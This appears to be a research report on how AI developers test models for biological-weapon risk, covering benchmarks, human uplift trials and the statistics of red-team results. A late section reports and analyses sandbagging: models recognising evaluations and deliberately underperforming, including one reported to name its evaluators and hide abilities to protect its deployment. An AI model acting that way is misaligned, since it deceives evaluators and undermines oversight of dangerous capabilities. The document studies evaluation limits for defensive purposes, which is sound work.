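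Many studies don't explain what they mean by harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own.

Comparisons between models can mislead even when the same judge scores them all, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models respond harmfully to half of all requests, and a judge is right 80% of the time about both. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses but also flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful responses and flags 16% of its harmless ones, the rate will be 46%, and the second model will look safer although the two are equally dangerous.

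A fair comparison between models would use the same requests and number of attempts, and check the judge's errors separately for each model. Uplift ratings from different companies' expert panels need similar care, because a score of 2 means something different when the specialists spent a week imagining a well-funded laboratory than when they spent an afternoon imagining a student.

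## Whether either method predicts real help to an attacker

Benchmark scores and red-team ratings are both proxies for real misuse, in which someone uses a model to get further towards a weapon than they could without it. Even a perfectly repeatable score might predict such misuse badly. Specialists in testing divide this problem into construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and criterion validity, which is how far its results predict the outcome that matters.

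A test can measure an ability accurately without predicting an outcome, and the reverse is also possible. Burgess's parole points predicted reoffending fairly well, so they had criterion validity, but they didn't measure any particular ability. A virology benchmark might measure troubleshooting accurately and still predict little about attacks, if most attackers would fail for some other reason.

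### Measuring the right ability

A model that does well on multiple-choice questions has shown that it can recognise correct answers, but an attacker would need it to produce them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, illustrates the difference with a geography question. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos might still pick Vientiane from a list that also contains London, Paris and Rome. Batalis adds that finding errors planted in published laboratory instructions isn't direct evidence that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

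*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, still relies on planted errors. Experts change a detail in a set of instructions, such as an incubation temperature, then describe the failed result and ask what would explain it. Some of the instructions are unpublished, which partly answers the objection that anyone could look up the correct version. But the experts choose errors that would unmistakably ruin the experiment. A real failure can have several small causes, and the person asking for help may not have noticed any of them.

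### Harmless substitutes for an attack

Criterion validity is harder to establish, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Researchers instead run uplift trials on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard measure for such trials, which they call harmful capability uplift:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

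A value of 1 means the model made no difference. They also want a third group of results, from the model working alone, to show whether people add to what it can do or only pass on its answers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that trials don't always find.

The ratio can mislead when unaided performance is very low or fairly high. A rise from 1% to 5% gives U = 5, but a rise from 25% to 100% gives only 4. Performance on a harmless task also may not predict performance on a harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one harmless task explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar ones. That would be useful, but the final step from harmless tasks to the weapon itself would remain an assumption.

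### Planning a weapon on paper

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The internet-only group averaged 25% (±13 points), the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). U, the ratio of a model group's average to the internet-only average, was therefore about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, and every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic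 still thought the result was too close to rule out the danger, and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The caution was reasonable given how few people took part. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.86, above the limit. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

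The upper limit had a different problem, because five times 25% is 125%, as Ho and Berg pointed out. A gain of 80 points would have meant a score of 105%. If the rubric stopped at 100%, no model, however helpful, could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant risk.

This trial is also a weak check on expert judgement, because experts graded the plans. Deloitte's specialists also red-teamed Opus 4 and wrote one of its knowledge tests. If they were wrong about what makes a plan workable, the same error could have affected all three results. Anthropic describes written trials as much weaker substitutes for carrying out a plan, which also depends on materials, persistence and practical skill.

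### Novices answering benchmark questions

The Scale AI and SecureBio trial, in which novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, used benchmarks as its tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding and design tasks, each either with models or with only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, and those with models could consult several leading ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

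Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5%, and novices with models 25.3%. The novices would have roughly doubled their score by copying the models' answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

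One long virology task showed no benefit from models, with average scores of 53% for people who had them and 58% for those who didn't. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the remaining work was mostly interpreting it. They had also left out part of the participants' instructions by mistake. Still, the result suggests that a model helps less once someone has found the right document.

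This trial is good evidence that novices can access much of the knowledge in the models. But because the tasks were benchmarks, it couldn't test whether a higher benchmark score leads to success in a laboratory. Only ten people took part, so even though they answered many written questions, the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models.

### Novices at the bench

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals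 were four with o1 and three without, and staff had helped people who got stuck.

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial so far in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

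Participants tried to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants got safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no laboratory instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff, most of whom didn't know who had a model, judged success by measurements such as how many cells were alive, so neither the participants' confidence nor a grader's impression could affect the result.

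Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models may have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Results on the individual tasks looked better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight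 than the main comparison. Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes that the effect probably wasn't large.

The same generation of models had looked far more impressive on written tests:

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Model alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) | 22.2% |
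| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | – | – |
| All three main laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on tests of virology, laboratory instructions and DNA assembly. The tests covered some of the skills the trial needed, but the scores poorly predicted how much the models would help.

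### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

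Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. But those who used the models more did no better in cell culture, so more use wouldn't necessarily have helped.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reported a third explanation after reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. This required only a computer, so the models should have been especially useful.

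The success rate for the practical work in the model group may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original analysis. That analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them made the correct DNA, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and the notebooks showed that some then used them. Others chose the right pieces but the wrong way to join them. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked.

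Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 went wrong in these choices and 17 failed afterwards, so practical skill was clearly not the only obstacle. The models often gave incorrect advice about this task, which probably explains some of the 31 failures. Participants also gave the models incomplete information and may have ignored good advice. The 41% success rate among people who chose correctly doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had, because those people may also have been better in the laboratory.

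Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled poorly written questions better, so they expect a new trial to show a larger benefit. That seems likely, but nobody has yet shown how much of the improvement in advice would carry over to lab work.

Planning DNA work from start to finish is still hard for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which requires a complete and usable plan. It failed 14 of the 50 tasks that involved writing laboratory instructions, even with ten attempts at each. Its failed plans usually read like good ones, and only someone who already understood the experiment would see the mistakes. The tasks in the 2025 trial were simpler, so a model that does badly on this benchmark could still have helped those participants.

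### What this means for scores and for specialists

The trial weakens the argument that a model which outscores virologists can help a novice as much as a virologist would. Benchmark questions come from experts, who use the right terms and include the details needed for an answer. A novice may leave out a crucial detail and may not recognise a bad answer. The Virology Capabilities Test could accurately measure how models handle well-described problems but be a poor predictor of how they handle badly described ones.

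Laboratory work has supported a benchmark in at least one case. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a model write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. They ran the instructions three times with real materials, and sequencing confirmed that all three had worked. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because the researchers showed it each software error until none remained. Three runs are very few, but the result suggests that a model's user may need less practical skill when a robot does the work.

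The results also weaken the case made by specialists who thought tacit knowledge provided most of the protection. Seventeen people failed after choosing the right DNA and method, which fits that view. But more than half the novices managed cell culture without a model, even though it depends heavily on practical skill, including keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye. If wrong advice explains much of the overall result, better models could remove some of the protection.

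The virologists who predicted the results for Parry and colleagues underestimated the practical difficulties. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would complete the main tasks with only the internet, compared with the superforecasters' 8%. But the virologists expected the models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected the models to double it. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well novices would do in general, with or without the models.

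Red-teamers who had examined a particular model's answers described the problem better. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Opus 4, one of the models in the laboratory trial, Deloitte's specialists found that it increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Their findings roughly match the trial's result, in which novices got through more steps but did not finish more often. However, this is only one case, and the specialists were judging different tasks.

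### How much testing relied on benchmarks

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers in June 2025, shortly before the laboratory trial began. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published no biological tests.

Benchmarks were easy to compare, while companies often described their other tests too briefly for outsiders to know what they measured. Models had outscored human experts on most written tests, which Ho and Berg considered ambiguous evidence about weapons. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop weapons, but didn't rule it out, so they thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards.

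They also noted that the tests barely covered the need for equipment and laboratory space, which are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. The laboratory trial provided both, so it could overstate what a novice could achieve alone. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) reviews hundreds of papers to examine how far evaluation results are from an estimate of real risk. Turner had previously worked at Signature Science, which helped develop some of Anthropic's tests. The review covers benchmarks, human trials, the screening of DNA orders and developers' safety policies. This range is appropriate because an estimate of risk would have to include how many people might attempt an attack and what else might stop them, and benchmark scores measure neither.

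Making benchmark questions harder does not by itself show that scores predict real help to an attacker. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a harder group still did, and recent models had gained most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The analysis can identify which tasks distinguish between models, but the idea that those tasks predict harm is still a hypothesis.

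### The limits of trials

Trials come closer to measuring real help to an attacker, but they take a long time. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its leaders in an account published by METR (2026). Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. By then, many users had already replaced the models it tested.

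The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. According to the METR account, a shortage of skilled staff is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. The account proposes running large trials about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. This would work only if a developer could still tighten safeguards after a bad result, which it could not do after releasing an open-weight model.

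Small effects are also very hard to detect when few people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and suggest U = 5 as an example. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 13 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

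where 13 reflects the 95% chance of detection and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Starting from 6.6%, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 53 people per group, and Active Site had more than that. Detecting a doubling takes about 525. The trial could therefore say something useful about very large effects but not about moderate ones. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, which would have made the difference much easier to see.

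Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such trials should aim for statistical significance, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck. The reanalysis supports part of their argument, since the conversations and notebooks showed why people failed, which the success rates could not. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, and carefully observing ten people can't establish that.

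Results also depend on who takes part and how well they use AI. Half the participants in the Active Site trial came from biology-related fields, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, reports that participants often use models less than researchers expect, though they can also rely on them too much. Most of the specialists interviewed for it wanted participants in safety trials to be trained in AI or already familiar with it. Such participants could show more of what a model makes possible but would be less typical of novices.

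Other researchers worry about the construct validity of the trials themselves. Several of those interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that existing experiments were poorly controlled or didn't answer the question they were designed to answer. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes remedies including shared libraries of standard tasks and tracking software versions. Standard tasks would make it easier to tell whether a different result came from a better model or a different experiment.

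Vaccaro and colleagues hope that developers could eventually predict U from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. This would directly test the criterion validity of the benchmarks, at least for harmless tasks. It would need many comparable trials, each linking a known model to a measured effect. The Active Site trial can supply only one such result, because participants could switch freely between models. Researchers could test red-team ratings in the same way if specialists recorded them before each trial.

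Even a large effect in such a trial would leave the effect on real attacks uncertain. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices with models completed the main tasks, compared with 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because much else has to happen before an outbreak.

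None of these trials covers CB-2, which concerns expert teams developing new weapons. According to the METR account, such trials will probably be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Safe substitutes are also harder to find, because a team that succeeds may discover something dangerous.

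## What a clean result can prove

Without uplift trials, a developer that wants to show its model falls short of CB-2 has to rely largely on what testers looked for and didn't find. Medical statisticians worked out long ago how much such a null result can prove. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies their reasoning to both benchmarks and expert red-teaming of AI models.

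Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. Evaluators send each one to a model and count the harmful answers. This tests a model's safeguards more than its abilities, but the arithmetic applies to any test that either finds something or doesn't.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of such requests. The chance that it gives none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

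p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is called the rule of three. For 520 prompts, the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. A model with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of giving at least one harmful answer during the test. But a model at that rate could still pass, and someone who then sent it several hundred similar requests would probably get a harmful answer.

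James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to surgeons who reported perfect records in keyhole surgery. None of the published series they selected included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the series.

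These figures are worst cases, and other knowledge can make them implausible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old dye. Someone who had expected the two dyes to be about equally risky could reasonably set the limit at 0.11%. That expectation came from long experience with the old dye. Evaluators have no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks, so they have less reason to assume the true rate is far below the limit.

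### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

Λ = chance of the result if the model is dangerous / chance of the result if it is acceptable

The new odds that the model is dangerous are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them. Kaur reports the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds.

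In Kaur's comparison, a dangerous model gives harmful answers at a rate *p* and an acceptable one at half that rate. For a clean sheet, the ratio is therefore [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ. Two of the rates in the paper show what happens with 520 prompts. The last column adds what someone should believe afterwards if they started out thinking that the model was as likely to be dangerous as not:

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Likelihood ratio | Evidence from a clean sheet | Chance that the model is dangerous |
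|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 3.779 bits | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.375 bits | 44% |

If a dangerous model fails 1 in 100 prompts, it would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time, compared with 7% for an acceptable model, so a perfect score is useful evidence that a model is acceptable. If the dangerous model fails only 1 in 1,000, it would get a perfect score 59% of the time and the acceptable model 77%. A perfect score is then very weak evidence, because a dangerous model would often get one too.

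Larger tests help, but a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts to test for. Reducing the odds of danger tenfold takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, 4,602 at 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 at 1 in 10,000. The reduction needed depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, someone starting from even odds would need a hundredfold reduction, or 9,204 prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. To do this calculation, a developer has to specify the rate it wants to rule out, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' safety frameworks typically don't use explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

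Kaur also compares a clean sheet with a single harmful answer. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers 1 time in 1,000, the single harmful answer is the stronger evidence, at 0.625 bits. At 1 in 100, the clean sheet is 1.4 times as strong, which Kaur presents as good news for benchmarks. But at that rate both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous model would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one two or three. One confirmed example is still enough to show that a model can produce a certain answer, however many times it failed before.

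### Estimating rare failures with fewer prompts

Asking a model each question only once can miss harmful answers, because its answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked once, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when each was asked 10,000 times.

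They also found a way to estimate harm rates of about 1 in 10,000 for a given request from only 500 answers, by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaved more often and then correcting for the alteration. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the unaltered model and devotes more of its sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome.

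Another approach is to measure how close each request came to causing harm and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They warn that the forecasts depend heavily on which requests are in the small test.

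These methods weaken Kaur's limit on sample size, which assumes that evaluators only count harmful answers. But someone still has to define the harmful answer in advance, so the methods can't uncover an ability that nobody thought to test.

### One campaign is one trial

An expert might send a model a hundred messages in an afternoon, each based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages all follow from the same person's ideas. If the expert started with the wrong approach, the later messages would probably miss the danger too. A second trial requires a different person who starts over without the first expert's notes.

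The value of a clean campaign depends on two rates. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the campaign reports a danger when there is one, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one when there isn't. The evidence from finding nothing is then

log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

Suppose a red team correctly flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. It will find nothing in 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a clean result reduces the odds of danger ninefold. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, enough to lower a 50% probability of danger to 10%. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

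Now suppose the team also raises the alarm about 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because it treats any fluent answer about viruses as a danger. It will find nothing in 10% of dangerous models and 15% of acceptable ones, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. If the chance that the model is dangerous was even before the campaign, a clean result lowers it only to 40%. Five independent clean campaigns by such teams would together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single one by the better team.

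A clean result from a red team that rarely raises the alarm is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the team detects 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. Its warnings deserve attention, because they are ten times as likely for a dangerous model as for an acceptable one. But if a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result lowers that chance only to 45%. A developer could hire such a team in good faith and for years take more reassurance from its clean results than they justify.

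### Positive controls

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions when a study reports no side effects: how many patients were followed and for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Counting prompts or campaigns addresses only the first question. To address the second, evaluators can use a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. They give the model to the red team without saying what it is and see whether the team finds the ability. Repeating this gives an estimate of *q*₁.

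Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers detect the ability. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether a clean campaign provides three bits of evidence or almost none. They can't infer this from the testers' qualifications, because even distinguished biologists may be bad at getting a model to show what it can do.

A few controls would not establish a team's detection rate either. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a team that succeeds in all five of its control campaigns might have a true detection rate as low as 55%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, its finding no dangerous capability would then provide only one bit of evidence. Ten successes out of ten would raise the lower limit to 74% and the evidence to about 1.8 bits. Ten controls would be expensive, since Anthropic once estimated that understanding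 a model's abilities in one field takes at least 100 hours of specialists' time.

CB-2 is harder because it is unclear which model could serve as the control. Specialists judged Mythos 5.1's original ideas weak, but nobody has shown how reliably they would recognise a model that could replace a world-leading scientist. A developer might train a model in an obscure but harmless specialism and see whether a panel discovers how good it is. That would test the panel's skill at drawing out expertise, but not its judgement about weapons.

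Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires a control, and Kaur considers this rate harder to measure because evaluators need a model they already know is acceptable. An old, weak model would qualify, but the panel might recognise it at once and stop looking. If evaluators can at least set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, they can use that limit to estimate cautiously how strongly the team's failure to find a problem suggests that a model is acceptable.

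### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the rest, so ten versions don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it with a design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Every prompt counts fully if ρ is 0, while each cluster counts as a single prompt if ρ is 1.

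With ten prompts per cluster and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With 25 per cluster and the same ρ, they are equivalent to about 153, and the limit is close to 2%. Kaur treats substituting the effective sample size in this way as a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the clusters directly.

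Questions in real tests can be heavily clustered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The true standard error was 3.05 times what it would have been with independent questions. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions.

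Evaluators can also be unclear about what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of them were harmful. A user would want to know that number, but the published figures only show how many prompts were risky.

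The same caution applies to expert teams. Clean results from five independent campaigns, each by a team with 90% detection and 10% false alarms, would provide 15.85 bits of evidence. If the teams had the same briefing and would all overlook the same danger, their five results together might provide little more than the 3.17 bits from one.

### From harmful answers to abilities

Kaur invented the 90%, 10% and 85% rates to illustrate the formula, and no published red team has shown that it achieves the first two. The comparison with 4,400 prompts therefore shows what a good campaign could be worth, but not that any actual campaign is worth that much.

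Ability comes in degrees, but the framework also treats a test as either finding harm or not. A virology score of 58% isn't a clean result, and neither is a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. Evaluators can still apply the likelihood ratio to such results if they know how often dangerous and acceptable models get them. Early models' failures on textbook biology were reassuring because a dangerous model would seldom have failed so badly. But nobody knows how often a panel would give a CB-2 model a median rating of 2.

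A clean result also covers only the kind of prompts that evaluators used. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers would write.

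Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but can't show that it lacks one, because a failure may only reflect how evaluators used the model. On one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

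Newer models also gain from larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by about 12 points on average. On a set of hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

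Some of the measured gain would be hard for an attacker to use. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, and in some runs the model learned whether each one was correct. An attacker planning a biological weapon would not get that feedback. On a medical test and one of the two software engineering tests, more computing power raised scores by only about 0.3 points. Scores that barely rise with more computing power are better evidence of a real limit than one low score, although different tools might still raise them.

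Barnett and Thiergart accept that, to assess misuse, evaluators would in principle only need to draw out more of a model's capabilities than any attacker could, not everything it could ever do. That may be realistic against an amateur, especially if evaluators have a version without refusals and the attacker doesn't. It is much less realistic against a government, or against anyone once the model's weights are public. In Kaur's terms, *q*₁ should be the chance of finding what the relevant attacker could find, so a clean campaign may be good evidence that a student couldn't misuse the model but poor evidence that a state laboratory couldn't.

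### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) summarises evidence that some models can tell evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, describes tests by Apollo, an outside evaluator, in which Meta's Muse Spark named its evaluators in its reasoning and sandbagged to protect its deployment. Much of the evidence comes from tests of how models behave when given a chance to misbehave, so it shows little about how much sandbagging lowers biology scores.

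Even a small chance of sandbagging can make repeating a test nearly useless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and hide its ability completely. If hiding were impossible, five clean campaigns by the 90%-and-10% team would reduce a 50% chance that the model is dangerous to about 1 in 59,000. With the 20% chance of hiding, one clean campaign reduces it to 24%, and five leave it at 25%. By then, a dangerous model that had escaped notice would almost certainly be hiding its ability, and more clean campaigns can't rule that out.

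Benchmarks fail in the same way, because a single decision to underperform would affect all 520 answers. Positive controls can also mislead. Kaur notes that the measured detection rate will be too high if the control model cooperates and the model under test doesn't.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behaviour alone can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can act exactly like one that lacks the ability. Trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't solve this, but a more discerning evaluator might. The paper also predicts that adding random noise to a sandbagging model's weights should bring back the answers it was hiding, so its performance would rise when the noise would normally lower it. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training the model on the task, which might force it to show what it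 can do. They warn that this works only where people can supply examples of success, and there may be no such examples for the new weapons in CB-2.

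## How developers have weighed scores against judgement

A developer has to choose safeguards before a release, even when tests leave the danger uncertain. It can rely on scores more for some kinds of danger than for others. Anthropic now relies mainly on people's assessments for decisions about biology and chemistry, but gives scores more weight in cybersecurity. For automated AI research, the company has a numerical threshold but no agreed way to measure whether it has been reached.

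### The 2025 safeguards decision

Anthropic had concluded for every model before Claude Opus 4 that it could rule out serious help to would-be weapon makers with basic technical training. In May 2025, it could no longer clearly rule out such help from Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic released the model with filters against weapons-related requests and better protection of its weights.

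Opus 4's result in the weapon-planning trial was within the limit that Anthropic had set, so the company could have made a less cautious decision based on the numbers alone. Caution had limited drawbacks for Anthropic, because the filters covered a narrow set of topics and it could still sell the model.

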